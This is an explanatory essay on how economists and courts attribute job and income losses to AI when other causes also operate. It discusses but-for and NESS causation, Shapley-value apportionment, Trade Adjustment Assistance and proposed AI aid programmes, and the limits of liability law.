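# Attributing economic harms to AI when several causes are at work

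## What it means to say that AI caused an economic loss

Attribution, in economics and in law, means saying how much of an observed loss a given factor caused. Attributing losses to artificial intelligence (AI) is hard because companies are adopting it while interest rates, weak demand, offshoring and tariffs also destroy jobs and move prices. A company that lays off staff after installing AI software may have lost customers in the same year, and it may mention only one of the two when it announces the layoffs.

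The losses fall into three kinds. Displacement is the loss of work because a machine or program now does the task. A price effect is a loss from paying more or earning less, as when an illustrator's fees fall because clients can generate pictures, or a household's electricity bill rises because data centres are bidding for the same power. In a market breakdown, trading stops working. Automated traders might all sell into a falling market until the price collapses, or buyers might abandon a marketplace because they cannot tell real goods from generated fakes. In every case, saying that AI caused the loss means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

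### The counterfactual

Saying that AI caused a loss requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had AI been absent and everything else the same. Lawyers make this comparison with the but-for test, under which a factor caused a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law of civil wrongs that Open Casebook reprints, makes this the ordinary definition of a factual cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because people care whether an act made a difference when they assign responsibility for a bad result.

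Suppose a customer-support centre employs 100 people. AI software alone would cut 20 jobs, and a fall in demand alone would cut 30. Both happen in the same year, and the centre cuts 80 jobs. That is more than the 50 the two would cut separately, because the software takes over the simple calls, and once the number of difficult calls also drops, the company no longer has enough work to keep its specialist teams.

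Without AI, the centre would have lost 30 jobs instead of 80, so AI caused 50 of the losses. Without the fall in demand, it would have lost 20, so the fall in demand caused 60. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 110, although the centre cut only 80 jobs and never had more than 100. The excess arises because neither factor alone would have destroyed 30 of the jobs (80 − 20 − 30). Removing either factor would have saved those 30 jobs, so both figures include them.

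Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide cancers among hazards. In a worked example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, no worker is exposed to both of two hazards, yet the usual formula attributes 16.7% of cancers to one and 37.5% to the other. These shares add up to 54.2%, although the two hazards together account for only about 44%. Shares calculated this way can even add up to more than 100%. So if a headline says that AI "accounted for" 50 of the centre's 80 lost jobs, readers cannot conclude that other causes accounted for the remaining 30.

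Keeping "everything else the same" can mean removing AI from one company or from the whole economy, and the two comparisons can give different answers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) sets out a model in which workers who lose their jobs to automation spend less, and every firm's revenue falls. A firm that automates keeps all the cost savings but bears only a fraction of the lost demand, while its rivals bear the rest. Suppose the support centre lost customers this way because of AI layoffs at other companies. Removing AI from this centre alone would save 50 jobs, but removing it from the whole economy would also prevent the fall in demand and save all 80. The model is deliberately simple and theoretical, and it shows that this effect can exist without establishing its size. A centre that refuses AI may also lose clients to a cheaper rival that uses it, in which case removing AI from that one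 company would save fewer than 50 jobs, perhaps none. A figure for "AI's effect" therefore means little unless its author specifies which companies' AI is removed in the comparison.

### The economy, the group and the person

"AI is costing jobs" can be a claim about the whole economy, about a group such as an occupation or a region, or about one person or firm. People mix these claims up, but one can be true when another is false. If the centre's former staff find work elsewhere, or if its clients spend their savings on hiring, total employment may not change even though the centre employs 80 fewer people. Regressions on whole countries cannot detect losses concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, which is why *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) adds a separate comparison of nine broad occupational groups.

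Going from the group to the individual is just as uncertain. For the support centre, the but-for figure of 50 does not identify which 50 people were affected. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses records of individual workers as well as averages for occupations, but it does not track anyone over time. Its results describe workers with given characteristics, not why a particular worker lost a particular job. In cases about toxic substances, American courts make a similar distinction between general causation (a chemical can cause a disease) and specific causation (it caused this claimant's disease). Under the section in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, a claimant who has shown general causation still has to prove specific causation.

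How much of this matters depends on how the answer will be used. An office that pays aid to workers has to know who lost a job and what they lost. It has to know the cause only if the legislature has written a proof-of-cause rule, which limits aid to people who lost their work because of a named factor. Under such a rule, officials must determine which of the 80 workers lost their jobs because of AI, or decide that the whole workplace qualifies. If aid is paid regardless of cause, all 80 qualify.

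To win a lawsuit, a claimant must link their own loss to one defendant's conduct and persuade the court that the conduct was wrongful, which is doubtful when a company has merely bought better software. An economy-wide estimate, however precise, establishes neither point.

Plans to share AI companies' profits may not require proof of a loss or its cause. Under a windfall clause, an AI company makes a binding promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The company has to pay only if its profits are large enough. Cause matters only if the people distributing the money want to reserve it for those whom AI harmed.

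### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose instead that AI alone would have closed the support centre, that the fall in demand alone would also have closed it, and that both happen at once. The 100 jobs would still be lost if either one were removed, so under the but-for test neither is a cause of the loss. The textbook example involves two careless campers whose fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed on its own. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, write that letting both campers off would violate common sense as well as justice.

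Statistics can go wrong in the same way. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain that when some people acquire two complete causes of a disease, a study comparing exposed with unexposed people will tend to understate the effect of the exposure, and may make a true cause look harmless even in an otherwise sound study. If a slump closed every centre, a researcher who compared those that had adopted AI with those that had not would measure an effect of zero. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a distinction drawn by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the factor, and etiologic cases, in which the factor played a part. AI produced no excess job losses at the closed centre, but it may have played a part in all 100.

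Lawyers address this with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Wright (1985) named it in *Causation in Tort Law*, reworking an earlier analysis by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all actually present and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. At the closed centre, one such set consists of the AI software and the company's freedom to shut the site. That freedom would not have been enough without the software, so AI is a cause. The fall in demand and the same freedom to shut form another such set, so the fall in demand is also a cause.

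*Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) treats the but-for test as a special case of the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, reliable only when a single sufficient set was present. Wright and Puppe also use the NESS test where no cause is either necessary or sufficient. If three people vote for a measure that needs two votes, no single vote passes the but-for test, but each passes the NESS test because it completes a winning pair. The order of events matters too. If AI causes the centre to close in January and its main client goes bankrupt in June, the bankruptcy did not cause the closure, because the centre had already closed.

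Calling something a cause does not settle what anyone owes. Wright and Puppe treat separately the "no worse off" limit, which can spare a defendant when the same injury would almost certainly have come about through something for which nobody is responsible, as is usually true of a fall in demand. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, reviewed a draft of the Restatement's rules on remedies and found that American law has not decided how far the limit reaches. When two wrongful causes occur at once, both wrongdoers can be liable for damages. When an innocent event follows the wrong but precedes the trial, damages stop at the date of that event. If a court ever held the January closure wrongful, the June bankruptcy would therefore limit the workers to about five months' pay. Where a wrongful and an innocent cause occur together, each enough by itself, the drafters took no position because they could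 not choose between the duty to repair the consequences of a wrong and the rule against charging anyone for what would have happened anyway. Sebok doubts the cut-off for later events, though he finds the case against it more attractive for a loss such as the ability to have children than for lost earnings.

Insurance law has gone further. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court interpreted policies that covered businesses for losses from Covid-19 cases near their premises. The government had responded to cases across the country, so no local case was necessary or sufficient for the restrictions that closed the businesses. The court said the but-for test was sometimes inadequate and treated every case up to the date of each restriction as an equally effective cause of it. It also overruled a 2010 decision about a hurricane-damaged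 hotel in New Orleans, under which the insurer did not have to pay for losses that damage to the rest of the city would have caused anyway.

That ruling interprets contracts, and the law firm DLA Piper (2021) pointed out that the insured and uninsured causes must share the same underlying origin and that insurers may still make deductions for trends unrelated to Covid-19. AI software has no common origin with a slump brought on by high interest rates, but it arguably does with a slump brought on by other companies' AI layoffs.

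### Dividing a loss between its causes

The NESS test determines only whether something was a cause of a loss. A court dividing damages among several causes, or a fund billing AI companies for their share of a loss, also needs to know how much each cause contributed. One common way to calculate this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. As *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains, the effect a cause adds depends on which causes are already present, so the Shapley value averages that effect over all the orders in which the causes could be added.

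With two causes there are two orders. If AI reaches the support centre first, it removes 20 jobs and the fall in demand then removes 60. If the fall in demand comes first, it removes 30 and AI then removes 50. AI's average is (20 + 50)/2 = 35 and that of the fall in demand is (30 + 60)/2 = 45, which add up to 80. Each cause carries what it would have done alone plus half of the 30 jobs that only the combination destroyed. At the closed centre, whichever cause arrives first takes all 100 jobs and the other takes none, so the averages are 50 and 50. For any number of causes *n*, the share of cause *i* is

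$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

where *S* is any group of causes that includes *i*, *s* is the number of causes in it, and *v(S)* is the loss that would have followed had only those causes been at work. *v* is a counterfactual for every group except the full one.

Ferey and Dehez propose using the Shapley value to divide damages among wrongdoers. In one example, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond. The first pours 50 units, the other two pour 30 each, and 75 units are enough to kill the fish. Only the first firm is a but-for cause, so it would pay all the damages under that test. Under the NESS test, all three are causes. Under the Shapley value, the first firm pays two thirds of the damages and the others pay one sixth each. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* points out that the NESS test and the Shapley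 value use the same contributions, but the NESS test requires only one scenario in which a party made the difference, while the Shapley value averages the party's effect over all scenarios.

Other divisions of the centre's 80 jobs are just as easy to compute.

| Way of counting | AI | Fall in demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each would have done alone | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| But-for effect | 50 | 60 | 110 |
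| AI counted first | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Fall in demand counted first | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| In proportion to the separate effects | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Shapley value | 35 | 45 | 80 |

Every row uses the same three facts: 20, 30 and 80. Better data could correct those facts but could not pick the row.

The case for the last row rests on four conditions, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) sets out formally. The shares must add up to the whole loss, interchangeable causes must get equal shares, and a cause that never changes the outcome must get nothing. The rule must also be linear, which means, among other things, that dividing two losses separately and adding the results gives the same answer as dividing them together. Shapley proved that only his rule meets all four conditions. Ferey and Dehez regard the first three as obvious for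 the law and defend linearity because it matches the Restatement's practice of treating separable harms separately.

Anyone who accepts all four conditions has to accept the split of 35 and 45. The condition to question is the equal treatment of interchangeable causes, which gives AI and the fall in demand equal claims on the 30 shared jobs. A judge may not think the claims are equal, since the company chose the software but not the slump. American law allows for this by dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted version of the formula, in which the shared part need not split evenly, reproduces those two steps. With weights, AI's share of the centre's losses can be anything from 20 to 50 jobs. Dehez and Ferey's earlier paper, *How to Share Joint Liability*, shows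 that the weights can be inferred from any division to which no group of wrongdoers could object. For example, a judge who charged AI with 41 of the 80 jobs would have put 70% of the weight on AI, because 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 41.

Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, also start from the NESS test but arrive at a different average, a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power. In its standard form, the index counts the combinations in which a party makes the difference and weights them equally. It agrees with the Shapley value when there are two causes, but for the salmon pond it gives 60%, 20% and 20%, where the Shapley value gives about 67%, 17% and 17%. Deterrence does not obviously favour one approach either. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* reports that the NESS test and the Shapley value both give injurers the right incentives, essentially because the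 victim receives full compensation under each.

Even when everyone agrees on a formula, AI's share of a loss depends on how the causes are listed. At the closed centre, AI and weak demand each get 50 of the 100 jobs. Suppose an analyst replaces "weak demand" with high interest rates and tariffs, each of which would have closed the centre by itself. With three sufficient causes, AI's share drops to 33 jobs, although nothing about the centre or its history has changed.

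## The case for aid to workers whose job loss is traced to AI

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US government program that began in 1962 and has been closed to new workers since 2022, paid for retraining and provided extra income support for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, but only after officials found that trade had caused the loss. Several lawmakers and researchers want a similar program for automation and AI.

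### Why pay these workers in particular

New technology usually helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot. Suppose the support centre's AI software saves a million customers $2 each and costs 50 workers $20,000 each. The customers gain $2 million and the workers lose $1 million. A $1 charge on each customer would repay the workers in full and leave every customer $1 better off.

The economist Nicholas Kaldor made this argument about tariffs in 1939. As Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, Kaldor argued that a government could tax those who gained from lower tariffs, compensate those who lost income, and leave nobody worse off. He considered the change an improvement if compensation was possible, and left the decision to pay it to politics. Supporters of aid add that the losers remain worse off until they receive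 the money. Their version also explains why the cause of a job loss would matter. If the aim is that nobody should be worse off because of AI, the people to compensate are the 50 who would still have their jobs without it, not the 30 who would have lost theirs anyway because demand fell.

Leibenluft describes the losses that adjustment programmes address as significant, concentrated and persistent, unlike those from a temporary layoff in a recession. TAA participants fit that description. According to the U.S. Department of Labor (2020), they had a median age of 52, had typically spent more than eight years in the job they lost, and usually had no qualification beyond high school. Limiting a programme to such workers also leaves more money for each. The Century Foundation, a think tank, reported in 2019 that TAA spent an average of $13,000 per participant on training, compared with $2,861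 under the general federal programme. But it also found that a third of all Americans who lost long-held jobs between 2015 and 2017, for whatever reason, were still out of work in January 2018, so persistent loss is not unique to any one cause.

When President Kennedy's government was choosing to lower tariffs, he said that people hurt by the resulting competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". On this view the public has a responsibility to compensate them because it chose a policy for its own benefit, knowing that particular people would lose their jobs. The parallel with AI is looser, because no government installed the software at the support centre. Supporters can reply that governments could tax or restrict AI, and that letting a change happen is also a choice. But governments also allow online shopping and self-service checkouts, so this reply would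 extend the duty to almost every job lost to new technology.

Another argument for aid is political and does not depend on anyone being owed anything. People who expect to lose from a change may block it unless they are promised help. In 1954 the president of the United Steelworkers, David McDonald, proposed aid for workers hurt by imports, and a presidential commission rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. Eight years later Congress included it in the law that Kennedy wanted in order to cut tariffs. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who now runs a retraining nonprofit, makes a similar case about AI. She told Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, that the unemployment in prospect "could destabilize our country and our democracy". But politicians have less reason to keep funding aid once they have the support they wanted. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) grew when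 presidents needed votes for trade agreements and shrank or lapsed when they did not, so Leibenluft advises against using aid as a bargaining chip.

### How officials decided a TAA case

A case began with a petition on behalf of a group of workers, usually those who made the same product or provided the same service at one site. The workers, their union, their employer or a state employment office could file it. A certification could cover layoffs that happened up to a year before the petition.

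Investigators at the Department of Labor first checked that enough people had lost their jobs or were about to, usually 5% of the workforce or 50 people, whichever was fewer. Then they looked for a link to trade.

If the petition blamed imports, the firm's sales or output had to have fallen, imports of competing goods or services had to have risen, and that rise had to have "contributed importantly" both to the layoffs and to the fall in sales or output. The employer supplied figures on its sales, production and staff, and investigators surveyed its main customers about what they had bought from the firm and from abroad. Customers who had cut their orders while buying more imports were good evidence for the workers. If customers had bought less from everyone, weak demand was the likelier cause.

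For petitions based on offshoring, investigators asked whether the firm had moved the work abroad or started buying from abroad what the workers used to produce, and whether this had contributed importantly to the layoffs. The firm's sales did not need to have fallen.

Workers at a certified firm's suppliers and downstream producers could also qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015*, 2019). A supplier's workers had to show either that the certified firm had accounted for at least 20% of their employer's sales or production, or that losing its business had contributed importantly to their layoffs. The 20% test could be settled from the supplier's accounts, without deciding what had caused the layoffs.

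The 1974 Trade Act gave the Labor Department 60 days to decide whether to certify a group of workers for aid. That was enough time for a questionnaire and some phone calls, but not for a statistical study of the industry. Even so, the Century Foundation found that decisions were taking 100 days on average. Once the department certified a group, each worker applied to their state, which checked individual conditions but did not reconsider why the job was lost. Because the department certified or rejected the group as a whole, it never had to determine which of a firm's workers had lost their jobs to trade.

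Under the rules in force until mid-2021, the support centre's workers could have qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance if their employer had moved the calls to Manila, but not if it had given them to software. The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to investigate any petition since July 2022. According to its *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025), 1,147 petitions covering about 192,000 workers were waiting by March 2025, including several from sites of the call-centre operators TTEC, Teleperformance and Concentrix.

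### From "sole cause" to "contributed"

How much investigators must prove depends on a few words in the statute, and US trade law has used several versions.

In 1962, Congress came close to the strictest possible test, which would have required trade to be the sole cause of a job loss. Workers seeking aid had to show that tariff concessions were the major cause of the rise in imports, and that the rise in imports was the major cause of their job loss. Officials and lawyers generally took "major" to mean greater than all other causes combined. No petition succeeded until November 1969.

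In 1974 Congress replaced the earlier causation test for import safeguards, the temporary tariffs or quotas that protect a struggling industry, with *substantial* cause, defined as a cause that is "important and not less than any other cause". The same Act gave Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) an easier test, under which imports had to have *contributed importantly*, meaning they were a cause "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause". The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), H.R. 7805 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would revive TAA and delete "importantly" and its definition, so that imports need only have *contributed*.

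These definitions rank causes by size without explaining what makes something a cause. To rank causes this way, an investigator applying the definitions to AI would first have to choose a way to divide a loss among its causes. The table below uses the Shapley value, both for the support centre that lost 80 jobs and for the one that closed when either cause alone would have been enough.

| Wording | What AI's share must be | 80 jobs lost (AI 35, demand 45) | Centre closed (AI 50, demand 50) |
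|---|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | The whole loss | Fails | Fails |
| Major cause (1962) | More than all other causes combined | Fails | Fails |
| Substantial cause (safeguards) | Important, and no smaller than any other | Fails | Passes |
| Contributed importantly (1974) | Important, even if smaller than another | Passes | Passes |
| Contributed (H.R. 7805) | Any contribution | Passes | Passes |

The results in the middle rows depend on how the shared jobs are divided. If a judge charged AI with 41 of the 80 jobs at the first centre, AI would meet even the 1962 test. "Contributed importantly" gives the same result however the shared jobs are divided, because AI's share never falls below 20 jobs, a quarter of the loss. An investigator can therefore apply it without settling the arguments about formulas. Plain "contributed" would change the result only where AI's part was slight, for instance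 if software had eliminated two of the 80 jobs.

Because officials certify whole groups, all 80 workers would qualify under the looser wordings, including the 30 who would have lost their jobs from the fall in demand alone. Under the 1962 wording none would qualify, not even the 20 who would have lost their jobs to the software alone. Whenever causes are mixed, a group test has to make one of these mistakes, and the wording determines which.

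Whether something counts as a "substantial cause" can also depend on how the rival causes are grouped. In 1980 the US International Trade Commission refused protection to American carmakers, partly because some commissioners treated the recession as a single cause and found it larger than imports. Congress responded in 1988 by forbidding the commission to combine the causes of falling demand in a recession. If an investigator at the support centre followed that rule and split the 45 jobs attributed to weak demand into 25 for high interest rates and 20 for tariffs, AI's 35 would become the largest share and the test would be met.

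### Separating the causes at the World Trade Organization

International trade law has a stricter requirement. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, a government imposing safeguards or anti-dumping duties must show that imports injured its industry, and it must not attribute to imports any injury that other factors caused. Lawyers call the second requirement the non-attribution rule.

WTO tribunals have spent years working out how to attribute injury to imports when other causes are also at work. In a 2000 dispute over US limits on wheat gluten, a panel ruled that imports had to be enough by themselves to cause serious injury. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, disagreed, holding that imports could cause the injury in combination with other factors. A year later it ruled against US import restrictions on lamb. The US commission had compared imports with each of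 six other factors and found each factor less important. The Appellate Body held that this ranking was not enough because it did not show how much injury the other factors had done, and that authorities had to separate the effects of the different causes. In a dispute over hot-rolled steel, also decided in 2001, the Appellate Body acknowledged that this might be difficult but still required it, without prescribing a method. A 2005 panel on memory chips went further and said that authorities should try to quantify the effects of other factors, preferably with simple economic models.

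At the support centre, an official following this rule could separate the 20 jobs that AI alone would have cut from the 30 that the fall in demand alone would have cut. The two causes have no separate effects on the 30 shared jobs, and the WTO agreements contain no rule for dividing those jobs.

Trade Adjustment Assistance never had to meet the standard of proof that applies to trade safeguards. A safeguard raises costs for foreign exporters who may have done nothing wrong, and their governments can challenge it. A country's own taxpayers fund aid to workers, so a mistaken certification wastes some public money but penalises nobody. That is a good reason to accept looser proof for an AI aid programme than for a tax or a damages award against a particular company.

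### Proposals for an AI version

The closest copy of Trade Adjustment Assistance is the U.S. Senate's *TAA for Automation Act of 2019*, introduced by Senator Gary Peters and three colleagues. The bill kept the 1974 wording and the Secretary of Labor as certifier, and added two ways to qualify. Workers could show that their own firm had shifted to "methods or systems primarily utilizing automation" and that the shift had contributed importantly to their layoffs. They could also qualify by showing that their firm's sales or production had fallen and that competitors' growing use of automation had contributed importantly to both the fall and the layoffs.

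The second route would cover a support centre that refused AI and lost its clients to a cheaper rival, but it would be harder to prove than the first. Customs officers record imports, but nobody records how much of a competitor's service comes from software, and the clients who switched may not know. Under the first route, workers laid off by a centre that kept 20 of its 100 staff would have to argue that it now works "primarily" by automation. The senators defined automation as "using technology to produce a good or service previously produced by human work". Investigators would not have to separate AI from older software, but the definition could cover almost any new machine. The senators also tied suppliers' eligibility to trade certifications alone, so workers at a firm that supplied an automated company would get nothing.

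The Century Foundation proposes assessing the cause of job losses by occupation instead of by workplace. It argues that automation may remove one or two bookkeepers from each of thousands of firms, too few at any of them to file a group petition. An independent board would publish a yearly list of occupations with above-average job losses that it could attribute in significant part to automation. Anyone laid off from a listed occupation could then apply individually, and a local office would decide. The support centre's call handlers would probably qualify and its payroll clerk might not, even if the same software replaced both. The board would also have to deal with mixed causes for each occupation, as investigators now do for each firm.

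*Making the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Work for the New Economy* (Curnin, Heintze and Johnson, 2021), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a Trade and Technology Adjustment Assistance programme. It focuses on what workers would receive, above all a new training platform. Its summary covers workers displaced by "emerging technologies, such as AI and robotics", but doesn't specify a causal test for eligibility or say who would certify workers.

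Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student, proposes that states drop the investigation. Larger US employers must give advance warning of a mass layoff, known as a WARN notice after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. Under Dunn's plan for "AI Adjustment Assistance", any worker who received a notice would be enrolled automatically. New York now asks employers to tick a box if AI caused the layoff, but enrolment would not depend on the box. All 80 of the centre's workers would be enrolled immediately. If the centre had let them go a few at a time, it might never have had to send a notice, and then none of them would be enrolled. The Century Foundation reports that employers file notices for only about half of plant closures.

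Congress has mostly avoided copying TAA in 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject in the year to mid-March and found that they concentrated on collecting data and supporting training. It questioned whether the measurements they call for, such as attributing layoffs to AI, were feasible. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would commission a study of a "Rapid Artificial Intelligence Adjustment Assistance Program" and federalise state laws on the development of AI models. Kennedy's bargain was similar, but in 1962 Congress created the aid programme itself rather than commissioning a study.

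H.R. 7805 concerns trade, but it could cover some job losses caused by AI. It would allow a single worker to file a petition and would cover agency staff and remote workers, who are common in customer support. Suppose a support centre replaced 75 people with software and moved five jobs to Manila. If all 80 workers belonged to one group, their lawyer could argue that offshoring had "contributed" to the group's layoffs, and the Secretary of Labor might certify all 80 without asking about AI.

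Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill of July 2026, would help workers without establishing what caused each person's difficulties. No worker would have to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause". Read literally, that wording leaves room for officials to require a weaker link, such as "contributed". But the Secretary of Labor would choose whom to help first using indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records and exposure to AI, and the priority groups include anyone receiving unemployment benefits. The 30 support-centre workers who would have lost their jobs anyway because of the fall in demand could join on the same terms as the other 50.

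## The case for making companies liable, and the rule that competition is lawful

Taxpayers fund aid programmes, and the companies that sell or install AI software pay no more than anyone else. Liability would instead make those companies pay damages that injured people claim in court.

One argument for making companies liable is fairness. A company that keeps the profit from an activity should also bear the losses the activity causes, because otherwise it profits partly at other people's expense. The other argument concerns incentives. A developer might be able to spend $1 million on tests that remove a one-in-ten chance of its software losing customers $50 million. The tests save the developer $5 million on average if it has to pay for the loss, but nothing if the customers bear it. The American judge Learned Hand defined carelessness in much this way in 1947, as failing to take a precaution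 that costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

The incentive argument works for harm that care could prevent. The support centre cut 80 jobs because the software worked properly, so testing could not have saved them, and the only precaution was not to install it. Awarding damages for those jobs would work like a tax on automation, so the case for damages depends on whether the workers' loss is a loss to society as a whole or a transfer to somebody else.

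### Harm without a legal wrong

Courts seldom award compensation for carelessness that causes pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money with no injury to the claimant's body or property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), road contractors cut the power cable to an English steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded the steelworks £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for four more batches that the works could have melted during the power cut. Judges worry that one mistake could bankrupt anybody if every business that lost a day's trade could sue. Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A fault in AI software that thousands of companies use could create this kind of liability.

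There are exceptions, mostly where the claimant relied on the defendant's advice or had a contract. But a worker or business displaced by AI also faces an older obstacle, the rule that competition is lawful. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a new school and driven fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12. They lost because the rival had harmed them without doing them any legal wrong, so even proof that every departing pupil had left for the cheaper school would not have helped them.

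The same rule covers an illustrator whose clients switch to generated pictures and a support centre that loses contracts to an automated competitor. It also covers most American employees, whom employers may dismiss for any reason not forbidden by statute or contract. None of them would have a legal claim even if they could prove with certainty that AI caused the loss.

### Losses that somebody else gains

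The economic defence of this rule rests on a distinction between real and pecuniary externalities, which are effects on people who had no say in a transaction. A real externality uses up or destroys something. For example, when a data centre's gas turbines pollute the air, the neighbours' health suffers and nobody receives what they lose. A pecuniary externality works only through prices, so one person's loss is another's gain. When data centres bid up the price of electricity, for example, power companies receive the extra money that households pay.

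Suppose an illustrator sells ten pictures a year at $500 each and could earn $250 doing other work in the time each one takes. A company starts selling generated pictures at their supply cost of $200 each. The ten clients switch and save a total of $3,000. The illustrator changes jobs and loses $2,500. Society is $500 better off because each picture now costs $200 to supply instead of $250 of the illustrator's time.

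If the company owed the illustrator damages, it would take in $2,000 and pay out $2,500. It could cover the damages by raising its price from $200 to $450, and the ten clients would still save a little. But anyone willing to pay more than $200 and less than $450 would go without a picture. That is the efficiency argument against liability, but without liability the illustrator is $2,500 poorer. Economists who accept this argument can still support compensating the illustrator with public money, as Kaldor's argument about tariffs allows.

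The defence also assumes that markets work well. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is poor or people cannot insure themselves, effects that pass through prices can make the whole economy less efficient. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes one such effect, in which each firm that automates bears only a fraction of the loss in demand that its layoffs cause. This weakens the claim that displacement is a harmless transfer, but it does not identify a particular firm to hold liable, because the firms cause the loss together.

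Three other failures do point to a defendant: market power, deception and infringement. If the picture company had no competitors, it might charge $450 anyway and keep the $2,500 that the illustrator lost. Making it hand over that profit would leave the people priced out at $450 no worse off. American law permits a monopoly earned with a better product but forbids one that a company gets or keeps by shutting rivals out. If the company deceived clients by passing off generated pictures as hand-drawn, they would be paying for something they did not get, so no honest gain would offset the illustrator's loss. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) the US Supreme Court confirmed that a business can sue over sales it lost to false advertising. Infringement occurs when the rival has used something that belongs to the claimant, such as the illustrator's own pictures.

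Once there is a wrong of this kind, lost sales count as damage. Courts then have to work out how many sales were lost because of the wrong.

### How courts have dealt with tangled causes

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women and that gave some of their daughters cancer decades later. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not find out which one had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made her mother's pills. In 1989, New York's highest court went further and refused to excuse even a company that could prove this.

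An illustrator who lost $30,000 to generated pictures could use market-share liability in the same way. Three companies with 50%, 30% and 10% of the market would pay $15,000, $9,000 and $3,000, leaving $3,000 unpaid. But in *Sindell* the uncertainty was about which maker was responsible, and the disease itself was strong evidence that DES was the cause. Commissions also fall in recessions, and market shares cannot show how many would have been lost anyway. American courts have been reluctant to extend the rule to products that differ from maker to maker. New York refused it for handguns in 2001, and AI models differ in their abilities and training data.

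Antitrust law addresses the other half of the problem, separating the damage done by unlawful conduct from the rest. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), about two million cable subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of building a local monopoly. They offered four theories of how this had raised prices, but the trial judge accepted only one, that Comcast had discouraged other companies from building competing networks. Their expert had estimated overcharges of $876 million by comparing actual prices with those in a market free of all four effects. The Supreme Court voted five to four to throw out the order that let the subscribers sue as a group. It held that a damages model must measure only the harm attributable to the accepted theory.

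A claimant who mixes losses from lawful and unlawful causes can lose most of an award. In 1980 a jury awarded the telephone company MCI $600 million against AT&T, which antitrust law tripled to $1.8 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages, partly because MCI's damages study had attributed all of its losses to unlawful conduct. The second jury awarded about $38 million before tripling. Courts accept less precise amounts once a claimant has shown that the wrong did some damage. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946) the Supreme Court allowed juries to make a "just and reasonable estimate", since the wrongdoer had created the uncertainty. An illustrator suing over pirated pictures could therefore offer a rough figure, but not one that included commissions lost to the company's lawful price cuts.

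The third approach is to agree on a formula. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, thousands of hotels, shops and restaurants that no oil had touched said they had lost trade. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had already lifted the bar on recovering pure economic loss for them, because it covers profits lost through damage to natural resources, whoever owns those resources. Without a formula, each business would still have had to show that the spill, and not the recession, caused its losses.

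In 2012 BP, which had leased the rig, agreed to a settlement that replaced this proof with tests based on a business's location and accounts. The settlement presumed that the spill had caused the losses of many businesses nearest the water. Businesses farther away could qualify by showing that their revenue had fallen and then recovered. In the outermost zone, this test required a fall of at least 15% over three consecutive months in 2010 compared with earlier years, and a rise of at least 10% in the same months of 2011. A furniture shop with summer revenue of $300,000 in 2009, $250,000 in 2010 and $280,000 in 2011 would have passed, with a fall of 17% and a rise of 12%. It would have passed even if its revenue had fallen because a nearby factory had shut for refitting.

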